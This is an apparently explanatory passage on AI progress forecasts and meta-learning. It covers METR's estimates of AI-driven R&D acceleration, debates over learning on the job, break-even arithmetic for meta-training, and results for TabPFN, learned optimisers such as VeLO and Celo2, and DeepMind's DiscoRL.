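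The argument depends on slow learners speeding up research, which isn't guaranteed. Large experiments need computing power, and replacing the researchers does not make the computers faster. Finding a new learning algorithm may also require more than trying many small changes to existing ones.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.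 METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling rules out the strongest claims that computing power is a bottleneck, but that a shortage could still slow research later. This supports the first step of Cotra's revised argument. AI has accelerated AI research before anyone has built a model that learns a job the way a person does.

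The later steps are less certain because some parts of research remain hard to automate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The article adds that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. This is the original long-horizon problem, now limited to one part of AI research. If good research judgement comes only from slow feedback, developers may need either long training runs or a system that learns faster to automate the rest of AI research.

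### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel made the opposite case in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the podcast, and found that they didn't improve with practice. A model might pick up Patel's preferences by the fourth paragraph of an essay they were writing together, but it lost them when the session ended. Patel compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after their first mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong.

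Patel concluded that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped at that point, even with more training data for each job. Patel also gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. Such a system would become extremely capable even without further improvements to its algorithm, because copies could learn different jobs and then combine what they had learned.

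The essay also contains a version of the long-horizon argument. Patel expected slow progress on AI that operates a computer, partly because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel added that developers were teaching models to use browsers and spreadsheets one skill at a time. This seemed inconsistent with short forecasts, since such training would be pointless if AI that learns like a human were coming soon.

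Two commenters on the June essay gave an answer much like Cotra's. One, who had helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. This commenter expected AI to become superhuman at coding first and then speed up the research that would produce flexible learning. The other, Ryan Greenblatt, thought AI would probably automate AI research before it matched the best human learners.

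Greenblatt supported this with a calculation. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime, while developers would soon be training models with 10^27 FLOP, or about 3,000 lifetimes. If a model could learn as efficiently as a person, using a similar amount of computation, developers would already have enough computing power for a vastly superhuman system. Greenblatt inferred that AI either learns less from each trial or needs more computation for each one. The second would mean a gain in sample efficiency without an equal gain in compute efficiency.

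By November 2026, Patel had largely accepted that automated research would come first. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

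But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities, that this makes them less productive, and that it is a mistake to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. These views are compatible, because a model may need to learn on the job to replace most office workers, but not to speed up the research that eventually produces a model that can learn this way.

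The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far automated research will go, and how soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and on that timeline a missing ability to learn could matter for much longer.

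### Two kinds of horizon

People debating these forecasts often mention METR's "time horizon", which is different from Cotra's effective horizon length. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America reports that in METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates those results with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

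A time horizon describes what a trained model can do, whereas effective horizon length describes how a model is trained. A time horizon of ten hours, for example, does not mean that the model needed ten-hour trials in training. It also does not mean that the model works for ten hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

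Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective treats the length of a training trial and the length of a task as the same thing. It describes Cotra's ranges as the planning horizons an AI would need, and concludes that METR's results rule out the range measured in seconds, because models already complete tasks that take people hours without being transformative. But a model could train entirely on one-second trials and still complete tasks that take a person a week, if the skills it learns from those trials generalise well enough.

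If anything, METR's results support the opposite conclusion. Language models get most of their training from predicting one token at a time, so their success on long tasks is some evidence that short-horizon training can teach much of what long tasks require. Developers also train models on long tasks, such as building financial models in a spreadsheet, which weakens this evidence.

Long time horizons don't resolve Patel's complaint either. METR bases its task times on people who have about five years of relevant experience on average. The tasks therefore mostly measure whether a model already has a professional's skills, and a high score doesn't show that the model could learn new ones over six months in a job.

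### Meta-learning in later forecasts

Later forecasters have mostly stopped asking how long each data point has to be. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that improves AI, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. The retrospective compares the two models by their assumptions about spending, the price of computation, the length of training runs and algorithmic progress. It doesn't list meta-learning separately, so a cheaper way to train a fast learner would count as algorithmic progress.

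The original forecast was furthest off on algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective reports that better algorithms have made training about 3 times as efficient each year, while Cotra and Davidson assumed improvements of roughly 30% a year. Together with growth in computation, this increases effective compute by 10.7 times a year. At that rate, a horizon a thousand times as long delays a transformative model by about three years. According to the retrospective, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, which would make the delay more than five years.

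Davidson's 2026 analysis also does not treat learning speed as a separate factor. It describes a loop in which more capable AI adds to the total research effort, which leads to still more capable AI. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions two other models of this kind, the AI Futures Model and a simplified version by a METR researcher, which estimates when AI will almost fully automate AI research. The AI Futures Project's forecasts use the length of tasks that models can complete, so better meta-learning would affect the forecasts mainly by making that length grow faster.

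It makes sense to count meta-learning as algorithmic progress if it reduces the computation needed to train a model. A forecaster who then subtracts a further saving for meta-learning may count the same improvement twice. But the usual measures of algorithmic progress can miss faster learning by the finished model. Cotra's estimate, for example, came mainly from a study of how much computation image classifiers needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. A model that took as much computation to train as before but could learn each new task from a tenth as many trials would show no progress by that measure.

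## When the savings repay the cost of meta-training

Meta-training lowers the total cost only if there are enough new tasks. Suppose that learning a task from scratch costs s, learning it after meta-training costs f, and meta-training itself costs C, all in the same unit. For N new tasks, ordinary training costs N × s and meta-learning costs C + N × f. The two totals are equal when

N = C / (s − f)

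This break-even number of tasks is the number of examples or amount of compute used in meta-training, divided by the saving per new task. In the linear example with 1,000 inputs and ten shared features, C is 2 million source examples, s is 100,000 and f is 2,000, which gives the 21 new tasks found earlier. For the robot cook, C is 10^20 FLOP and the saving is 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP per kitchen, so meta-training breaks even at 102 kitchens.

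Halving the saving per task doubles the number of tasks needed to break even. In the linear example, a learner that needed 51,000 examples per new task would save only 49,000, and would need 41 tasks to break even on the same meta-training.

The number rises faster if only some of the new tasks resemble the training tasks. Suppose the only way to tell whether a task does is to try the learner on it. Each unrelated task then wastes 2,000 examples before training starts again from scratch.

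| Share of new tasks that resemble the training tasks | Average saving per task | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98,000 | 21 |
| 50% | 48,000 | 42 |
| 25% | 23,000 | 87 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 250 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 667 |
| 2% | 0 | Never |

A learner that could recognise unrelated tasks in advance would avoid this waste, and at 10% it would break even after 205 tasks.

The formula also requires costs and savings to be in the same unit, and a source example may cost much less than an example of the new task. If a program generates source examples at a hundredth of the cost of collecting data from patients, 2 million of them cost as much as data from 20,000 patients, and meta-training recovers its cost on the first new task.

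### What belongs in the account

Published figures for training compute often cover only the final run, although researchers usually train many versions before one works well. *TILE* (2026), which describes a method for tables that contain text, reports a fuller total of about 15,200 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). Development, ablation studies and exploratory research took 6,500 hours, and testing and tuning rival methods took the rest.

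Someone also has to build the training tasks, either by writing a program that generates simulated kitchens or by paying for thousands of real experiments. The fast learner may be a larger network, which costs more to run per use. When the tasks change, the developer has to repeat at least part of the meta-training.

This extra computation can change the answer a lot. Suppose that in the linear example, two training runs fail before the third succeeds, building the tasks takes half as much computation as one run, and the larger network adds 28,000 units of computation to each new task. One unit is now the computation needed to process one example.

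| | Final run only | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-training runs | 2 million | 6 million |
| Building the tasks | 0 | 1 million |
| Saving in learning, per task | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| Extra running cost, per task | 0 | 28,000 |
| Break-even number | 21 | 100 |

If the kind of task changes after 80 new tasks, the developer has to repeat the meta-training before the first round has paid for itself. Later rounds may be cheaper because the developer knows what works. A single run costing 2 million would pay for itself after 29 tasks.

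Which costs to count also depends on who is deciding. A developer who has not started meta-training should include the cost of likely failed attempts. A user who can download the finished model needs to count only the cost of running it, because someone else has already paid for the rest.

### Predictions from small tables

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network that predicts one column of a table from the others. The table might hold patient records or loan applications. Each table is a new task, and each row with a known answer is one trial. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a version on about 130 million synthetic datasets. One training run took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, or about 2,700 GPU-hours.

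TabPFN outperformed every conventional method tested on 29 real classification datasets, even when each method had spent four hours on eight processor cores searching for good settings. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds per dataset on average, which is about 5,140 times as fast. Without tuning, it averaged 0.939 on a scale where 1 is the best result on each dataset and 0 the worst. CatBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, averaged 0.752 without tuning and 0.822 with it. For predicting numbers instead of categories, TabPFN took 4.8 seconds and its lead was smaller.

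The saving in trials was much smaller, as TabPFN needed half as many training rows to match untuned CatBoost. Nearly all of the speedup comes from avoiding the search for good settings, in which a conventional method trains repeatedly on the same rows. So for TabPFN, meta-learning mainly saves computation, whereas forecasters usually describe it as a way to save trials.

Calculating the break-even point requires converting between GPU time and CPU time. Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026), in *Beyond Foundation Models*, count an hour on an A100, a datacentre GPU, as 61.5 hours on one virtual processor core, and put the training of this TabPFN version at 460 A100-hours. Four hours on eight cores is therefore equivalent to about 0.52 A100-hours, so the savings equal the compute used in the final training run after roughly 900 datasets.

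That assumes the alternative is four hours of tuning, which favors TabPFN. Chistyakov and colleagues also report that the median table took 0.007 A100-hours with TabICLv2, an openly available rival, and 0.04 with 25 configurations of a conventional model. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) report in *TabICLv2* that training took the equivalent of 24.5 days on one H100, a faster GPU, which is about 1,180 A100-hours. At a saving of 0.033 A100-hours per table, training breaks even after about 36,000 tables.

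The averages are even worse for TabICLv2, at 0.48 A100-hours against 0.1 for the conventional model, presumably because a few very large tables dominate. Counting only computation, TabICLv2 would never make up for its training on that mixture of tables, however many it processed. This kind of model may therefore break even after several hundred tables, after many more, or never, depending mostly on the size of the tables and how much tuning the user would otherwise have done.

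Prior Labs, the company that now develops TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that users had downloaded the software more than three million times by May 2026 and that over 200 publications had applied it. Some downloads lead to no predictions and others to thousands, but use on 36,000 tables seems plausible.

The 2,700 GPU-hours exclude some development work. Hollmann and colleagues chose the settings of their synthetic-data program through random searches, training a network on one GPU for each candidate. Qu and colleagues mostly avoided such experiments in designing their own program, because testing each part separately was impractical and risked fitting the program to the test datasets. The design still mattered, since training TabICLv2 on its predecessor's synthetic data gave substantially worse results.

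Slower prediction also reduces the saving. On a table with 10,000 rows and 10 columns, the 2025 version of TabPFN took 0.2 seconds per prediction, and CatBoost took 0.0002. Someone who saved four hours of tuning would lose that time after about 72,000 predictions made one at a time. Storing the results of processing the training rows makes repeated predictions faster but uses more memory. Hollmann and colleagues recommended the model for tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and thought conventional methods would probably do better on larger ones.

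### Bigger models and better alternatives

Later versions have removed most of these limits. TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, handles a million rows. On tables of up to that length with up to 200 columns, it outperforms decision-tree methods tuned for eight hours. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published that September, reports that a member of the new model family ranks first on each of the seven main benchmarks. It also lists several competitors from the previous year, including Google's TabFM and EXAONE-Tabular.

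TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, about 30 times as many as the 2025 classification model, and takes up to twice as long as TabPFN-3 on large tables. Its time advantage over the best alternatives has also shrunk. In 2025, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than AutoGluon, a program that tunes and combines many models, did in four hours. TabPFN-3.5 outperforms AutoGluon's strongest 2026 setting in a fifth of the time. The two comparisons use different datasets and ways of measuring time, so the advantage has shrunk less than these figures suggest, but the saving per task always depends on the alternatives available.

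Some tables show no gain in accuracy either. Prior Labs found that conventional networks tuned for each dataset still did best on very large tables and on tables whose test rows come from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the decision-tree program XGBoost scored 0.819 on one collection of hospital records and 0.792 on another, while TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and 0.759. The paper also found that TabPFN-3 did almost as well with only 12 of its 24 layers, which suggests that some of the computation needed to run it is avoidable.

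Chistyakov and colleagues got some of the benefit without a larger model. They took 4,000 synthetic datasets of the kind used to train TabICLv2, tried 4,000 settings of a conventional model on each, and then picked a short list of settings that worked well together. A user with a new table fits the model with only the settings on the list, typically 25. This turns hyperparameter search into meta-learning, because the 16 million fits happen once and the list then works for many tasks.

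With settings chosen this way, a decision-tree model scored 1,313 on BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 varied datasets, against 1,279 for TabPFN-3. These scores are Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses against other methods. The decision-tree model took 4.4 milliseconds per prediction, while TabPFN-3 took between 243 milliseconds and 3.3 seconds. Six pretrained models ranked higher, including TabPFN-3.5, but for a user who makes many predictions, the faster model may well be the better use of the same synthetic data.

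Developers can also lower C by training for a narrower range of tasks. *TabOmics* (2026) describes small models for biological data with very many columns, which took 2.1 and 2.4 days to train on one A100. *TAFFY* (2026) reports 3,906 to 5,611 GPU-hours, on a different chip, for training its general-purpose models. A narrow model can recover its training compute after use on fewer tables, though fewer suitable tables exist.

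Prior Labs replaced TabPFN-3 after four months. Users could have kept using TabPFN-3, so the cost of training the new version has to be recovered from what it saves compared with TabPFN-3, which is less than what it saves compared with conventional methods.

### Learning from cheap experiments

A single training run of a large language model may take hundreds of GPU-hours, so an engineer can test only a few combinations of settings. Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLLMResearch*, trained an agent to choose these settings by practising on smaller runs. The agent is itself a small language model, with up to 4 billion parameters.

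The agent practised on records of finished experiments, so it could propose a setting and see the result within seconds. The experiments covered the shape of a network, the settings for pretraining, the settings for reinforcement learning, and the mixture of training data. For the data mixture, for example, the agent practised with results from a 3-billion-parameter model and then had to choose a mixture for a 7-billion-parameter model. Guo and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate successful searches and then used reinforcement learning to reward good proposals.

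Regret is 0 if the agent finds the best setting and 1 if it finds only the worst. With at most five attempts per task, average regret fell from 0.247 for the untrained model to 0.035 for the trained one. Reusing the best settings from the cheap runs worked less well, because the best settings change with scale.

The break-even condition in the paper is

K > (M × E) / (ΔS × α)

| Symbol | Meaning |
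|---|---|
| K | Number of new, expensive tasks |
| M | Number of cheap tasks used for meta-training |
| E | Cheap experiments per meta-training task |
| ΔS | Expensive experiments saved on each new task |
| α | Cost of an expensive experiment divided by the cost of a cheap one |

This is the same formula as before, with costs measured in cheap experiments. M × E is the cost of meta-training, and ΔS × α is the saving per new task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent practises on 10 tasks with 50 cheap experiments each, then saves 5 expensive experiments per new task. If an expensive experiment costs 20 times as much as a cheap one, the savings repay the 500 cheap experiments after 5 new tasks. If it costs only twice as much, they take 50 new tasks to do so.

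A high α helps so much that a developer may want to practise on the cheapest experiments, but these may resemble the real ones less, which reduces ΔS. Guo and colleagues tested an extreme case by having the agent practise only on experiments whose best settings were the worst ones in the final test. The agent's regret rose, but by less than an older meta-learning method's did, and the agent recovered once the practice set included more representative experiments.

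Guo and colleagues estimate that over 30 new tasks, their method would use 3.6 times less GPU time than searching from scratch for each one. They tested far fewer than 30 tasks and extrapolated from the average GPU time per task. The estimate implies that the method's up-front GPU time is at most 8.3 times (30/3.6) that of tuning one task from scratch, so the method should break even by about the ninth task.

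The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the formula leaves out the computation used to train the agent. The records also contain over a million GPU-hours of experiments, of which Guo and colleagues ran only about 4,000 hours themselves; other researchers had already run the rest. In a field without such records, somebody would have to run the practice experiments first. Guo and colleagues suggest using idle GPUs for this and point out that researchers often run small experiments anyway. That is a good reason for a laboratory to leave some of this computation out of its budget, but a forecaster estimating total computation should still include it.

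### A large cost spread over many tasks

Cotra's video-game learner would need many more tasks to break even. In the earlier comparison, meta-training took about 3,600 times as much compute as training an ordinary network on one game, and each new game then took almost none, so the learner breaks even after about 3,600 games. More players of the same game don't count toward that total, because a developer can also copy an ordinary network to every player.

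A general assistant could learn many more tasks, since every workplace has its own files, customers and habits, and each may require some new learning. Suppose that training the assistant costs $100 trillion, Cotra's short-horizon median at 2020 prices, and that a billion people each give it a million small tasks. The training then costs ten cents per task. If learning each task costs a dollar less with the trained assistant than from scratch, the savings repay the training ten times over.

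Nobody could have paid $100 trillion to train that system in 2020, because that is roughly what the whole world produces in a year. The developer has to pay for training before the first task produces any saving, so training can be unaffordable even if the savings would eventually repay it. Cotra's forecast is about whether a developer could afford the training. More users or a larger saving per task would help repay the cost of training, but would not reduce it.

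The two conditions can still affect each other if developers scale up in stages. The 2025 version of TabPFN needed only eight consumer graphics cards for training. Prior Labs now charges for commercial use of much larger successors, so the savings from one version can help pay for the next. But this works only if small versions are worth paying for, and by Cotra's account the video-game learner would not have been worth its price in 2020.

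## Learned optimisers and learned reinforcement learning rules

TabPFN is useful only for making predictions from tables, but a better training algorithm could help train almost any network. Some training runs are so expensive that the savings on very few of them might cover the cost of developing the algorithm. A learned algorithm that cut the computation for a $100 million run by a tenth would save $10 million on that run alone. It could also make a transformative model affordable sooner by lowering K in Cotra's formula.

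Researchers have tried using meta-learning to learn optimisers, which turn the gradients of the loss into changes to the weights. They have also tried using it to learn the part of a reinforcement learning algorithm that determines from the rewards what the network should do differently.

### VeLO and its 4,000 TPU-months

*VeLO* (2022), by Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google, describes an optimiser meant to train any network without adjustment. The main alternative is Adam, a hand-written optimiser that uses running averages of each weight's slopes to set the size of that weight's next change. Adam usually works well only after an engineer has tried several learning rates, or step sizes.

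VeLO computes a separate change for every weight, as Andrychowicz and colleagues' optimiser did, but it has two levels. A network with 512 units takes a whole block of weights as input, along with the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It outputs the weights of a much smaller network, with four units per layer, which calculates the change to each weight in the block. A block can contain millions of weights, so running the larger network only once per block saves a lot of computation.

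A program generated the training tasks by combining datasets, network designs and sizes at random. The tasks included training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimisers. The outer loop scored each learning run by its final training loss. To find out how to improve the optimiser, Metz and colleagues made small random changes to its weights, repeated whole training runs, and compared the final losses. They did this because differentiating through thousands of steps would have been extremely unstable. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or about 4,000 TPU-months. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) estimate that this was roughly ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

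Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each of which takes under an hour on one chip. For Adam, they tried 15 learning rates per task and kept the best. On about half of the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach VeLO's final loss, and on 14% it needed more than 16 times as many. VeLO also beat a variant of Adam on over 85% of tasks, even though they tried 1,000 settings of that variant on each task.

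VeLO took fewer steps on these tasks, which saved trials because each step uses a batch of examples. It also saved the computation and engineers' time spent on tuning. But meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million TPU-hours. Avoiding 14 extra one-hour runs on one TPU saves 14 TPU-hours, so savings on tuning alone would offset meta-training only after more than 200,000 such tasks. Large runs would offset it much sooner. If VeLO made them four times as efficient, it would offset meta-training after runs that would otherwise have used about 5,300 TPU-months in total.

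VeLO did worst on large models. Its advantage disappeared above about 500 million parameters, and it fell behind a carefully tuned Adam on an image model with 650 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned conventional optimiser after the same number of steps, even though VeLO processed four times as many examples per step. Only a few of its training tasks had involved models with at least 25 million parameters.

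### An independent test

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four tasks from a public benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The tasks were classifying photographs, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans and predicting properties of molecules. They compared VeLO with Adam and four other hand-written optimisers, all with default settings. They measured how long each optimiser took to reach a target performance and what loss it reached within a fixed budget.

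The first of their three conclusions is that VeLO does need tuning, because the user has to tell it in advance how many steps the run will take. It reached the training target in time on the advertising task only when they entered 75% of the true number, and on the molecule task only when they entered the full number.

VeLO also did not consistently find better solutions. After a fixed number of steps, it had the lowest training loss on one of four tasks and the lowest loss on unseen data on another. The first was the molecule task, the only one of six MLCommons tasks on which Metz and colleagues had found VeLO worse than a tuned Adam. This suggests that such comparisons depend heavily on details of the set-up.

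VeLO did not reduce the training loss faster than Adam, which reached the training target on all four tasks within the time limit, while VeLO reached it on one. On fresh data, however, VeLO reached the target on three tasks, and no competitor did so on more than two. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this was partly luck. On several of the tasks, fitting the training data too closely worsens results on fresh data, so an optimiser that fits the training data less well can score better. VeLO also took longer per step on some tasks, by almost 40% on the advertising task, so it completed fewer steps in the same time.

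VeLO's claimed fourfold speed-up was in training loss on small tasks similar to those in meta-training, and it did not hold up on these four larger tasks. Without that speed-up, there is little reason to expect VeLO to save more compute than the 4,000 TPU-months used to meta-train it. Four tasks are not many, though, and a user who wants a decent model without tuning might still be happy with VeLO's results.

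### Meta-training in a few hours

Later researchers mostly tried to reduce the compute needed for meta-training. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) meta-trained an optimiser in 24 GPU-hours, about a hundred-thousandth of VeLO's chip time. They first learned a rule for changing the weights, then froze it and learned a schedule for the size of the changes. Learning both at once made the optimiser overfit to its few training tasks.

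They also made those tasks more varied by rescaling each network's weights by a random factor. The rescaled network starts with the same outputs but responds differently to updates, so it is effectively a new task for the optimiser. Celo outperformed VeLO and 15 hand-written optimisers on a varied set of tasks outside its training distribution.

Celo's learned schedule did not carry over to large models, however, so its successor, Celo2, lets the user set the learning rate. Celo2 also rescales every update to a standard size, which prevents extremely large or small changes on unfamiliar tasks. Its meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four kinds of 8-by-8-pixel image. Moudgil and colleagues then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than the networks in meta-training. They tuned the learning rates of Celo2 and AdamW, a standard version of Adam,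 equally. Training with Celo2 remained stable and reached a lower loss than training with either AdamW or VeLO.

AdamW is no longer the strongest competitor. Muon, a hand-written optimiser from 2024, adjusts each update to a block of weights so that a few directions don't dominate it. Celo2 borrows this procedure and applies it to the learned update, whereas Muon applies it to a running average of the slopes. On a language model with 124 million parameters, the final losses were very close:

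| Optimiser | Final loss on fresh text |
|---|---|
| Celo2, default version | 3.3679 |
| Muon | 3.3564 |
| Celo2, with Muon's scaling factor | 3.3559 |

The last two rows differ only in the update that goes into the procedure, so the learned part of Celo2 reduced the loss by just 0.0005. Most of Celo2's advantage over AdamW probably comes from the part people designed.

Celo2 also takes about 1.3 times as long as Adam per step, though this varies by task, and stores about five numbers per weight, compared with three for Adam. To reach the same loss in the same time as Adam, it would need to take 23% fewer steps. A simpler version without Muon's procedure runs as fast as Adam but reaches a higher loss than the full Celo2.

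μLO (2024) scales a network's initial weights and updates with its width, so that an optimiser trained on narrow networks also works on wide ones. PyLO (2025) reduces the computation needed to run learned optimisers that are already trained. It provides versions of VeLO and a simpler optimiser for the machine-learning library PyTorch, with 86–88% less overhead than a straightforward implementation, and can train a billion-parameter model on a single A100. This saves computation on every later run, but only compared with running the same learned optimiser inefficiently.

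### Why long runs go wrong

An optimiser's mistakes affect its own later input. If it makes a poor update at step 100, the network at step 101 is slightly worse than it should be, and the errors can build up. Suppose, for illustration, that an early error grows by 0.01% per step. After 2,000 steps it is 22% larger, which may be too little to notice. After 50,000 steps it is about 150 times as large. Meta-training on runs of 2,000 steps would never have included a network with an error that had grown so much.

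The learned optimiser VeLO was meta-trained mostly on runs of up to 20,000 steps, then on some of up to 200,000. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, it achieved more in 46,000 steps than a conventional optimiser did in 184,000, and it kept a large advantage up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than the conventional optimiser and worse than in its own shorter runs.

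VeLO also had trouble resuming training. Every run in its meta-training had started from random weights, and when it took over a network that another optimiser had partly trained, the loss immediately jumped. This is a serious drawback for language models, which developers routinely train in several stages.

Longer meta-training runs are an obvious remedy, but they take more computation, and an optimiser that is still poor will often diverge before the end of one. Developers therefore use mostly short runs. Celo2's training runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, with lengths sampled to favour shorter runs. Half stopped before step 450, and fewer than a quarter reached step 1,000.

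Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that this wastes computation, because every run repeats the same early steps, which the optimiser soon handles well. Their method, ELO, saves the state of a run at its lowest loss, just before progress stalls or the loss starts to rise. Four times out of five, the next run resumes from a saved state, so the optimiser trains mainly on the later steps where it fails.

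On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because the optimiser was now training on the hardest part before it had learned much. Huang and colleagues fixed this by first training the optimiser to imitate a hand-written one, then gradually shifting to training it to reduce the loss. Meta-training still took under seven hours on one H100.

They tested the results on image classifiers trained for 50,000 steps. One learned optimiser was Celo2, and the other was a plain three-layer network that calculates each weight's update separately.

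| Optimiser | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Plain network | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Plain network with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ELO more than doubled the plain network's accuracy on the vision transformer, which is good evidence that short meta-training runs caused much of the failure. Celo2 gained far less because it already handled runs of this length. These gains in accuracy are for the same number of steps, but the learned optimisers needed more heavily altered training images than AdamW did to avoid overfitting.

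Larger models remain a problem for learned optimisers, even when longer training runs are less of one. Celo2 with ELO reached a lower loss than Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues say that their optimisers transfer across model sizes less well than strong hand-written ones, and suggest larger-scale meta-training and the scaling method from μLO as remedies. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 billion tokens, at least a thousand times fewer than current leading models use, so the optimisers would have to extrapolate much further to succeed at the frontier.

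Meta-training on too few kinds of task can also make an optimiser fail. *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) reports that optimisers meta-trained on a single small task gave poor and highly variable results on other tasks. Some alternated between making progress and diverging.

### Rules for learning from rewards

A reinforcement learning algorithm has to determine what an agent should learn from its experience, which is harder than adjusting weights to match known answers. When Oh and colleagues published their learned rule, Learned Policy Gradient, in 2020, they considered it an open question whether a machine could discover alternatives to basic ideas such as predicting future reward. Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* concluded that attempts to discover whole algorithms with little built-in structure had not yet succeeded.

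DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, is the most successful attempt so far. Its rule is a neural network, the meta-network, that replaces a hand-written loss function (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). The meta-network takes a short stretch of an agent's experience as input, including the rewards and the agent's own outputs, and produces targets for those outputs. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.

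Suppose a robot cook has a 10% chance of opening the cupboard beside the stove, opens it, and finds the pans. The meta-network might set a target of 30% for that action the next time the robot is in the same situation. Ordinary gradient descent would then adjust the robot's network to move the probability towards 30%.

The agent also outputs two lists of numbers with no predefined meaning. The meta-network sets targets for these too, so meta-training can produce new kinds of predictions. Some of these predictions rise shortly before a large reward, and some reflect how uncertain the agent's future choices will be. They seem to complement the usual predictions of future reward, since they respond to different parts of the screen.

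The outer loop trains a large population of agents, each in its own environment but all using the same meta-network. To improve the rule, it calculates a meta-gradient by multiplying the meta-network's effect on an agent's weights by those weights' effect on reward. For example, raising one of the meta-network's weights by 1 might raise one of an agent's weights by 0.2 after several updates, and raising that agent's weight by 1 might increase its reward by 5. The meta-gradient is then 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the outer loop raises the meta-network's weight. The full calculation covers every weight and averages over the population.

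### What DiscoRL achieved

DeepMind first trained a version called Disco57 on 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it scored an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 13.86 on those games, higher than any earlier published rule. On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. DiscoRL also took less time than MuZero, a strong hand-designed algorithm from DeepMind.

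The Atari score doesn't show that the rule transfers, because meta-training used the same games. The results on unfamiliar environments are better evidence. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on the survival game Crafter. It would have come third in a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, without rewards or subtasks designed for the game.

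A second version, Disco103, added ProcGen and the 3D environments of DMLab-30 to the training tasks. It did about as well on Atari and better on every other benchmark.

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 57 | 103 |
| Agents in the population | 128 | 206 |
| TPU cores | 1,024 for 64 hours | 2,048 for 60 hours |
| Core-hours | 65,536 | 122,880 |
| Crafter (not in training) | Competitive | Human level |

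Disco103 also came close to MuZero's results on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that was also absent from its training. More varied training therefore seems to produce a better rule, as the theory of shared features would suggest. But Disco103's training also used nearly twice the computation, so comparing the two versions can't show how much of the gain came from variety.

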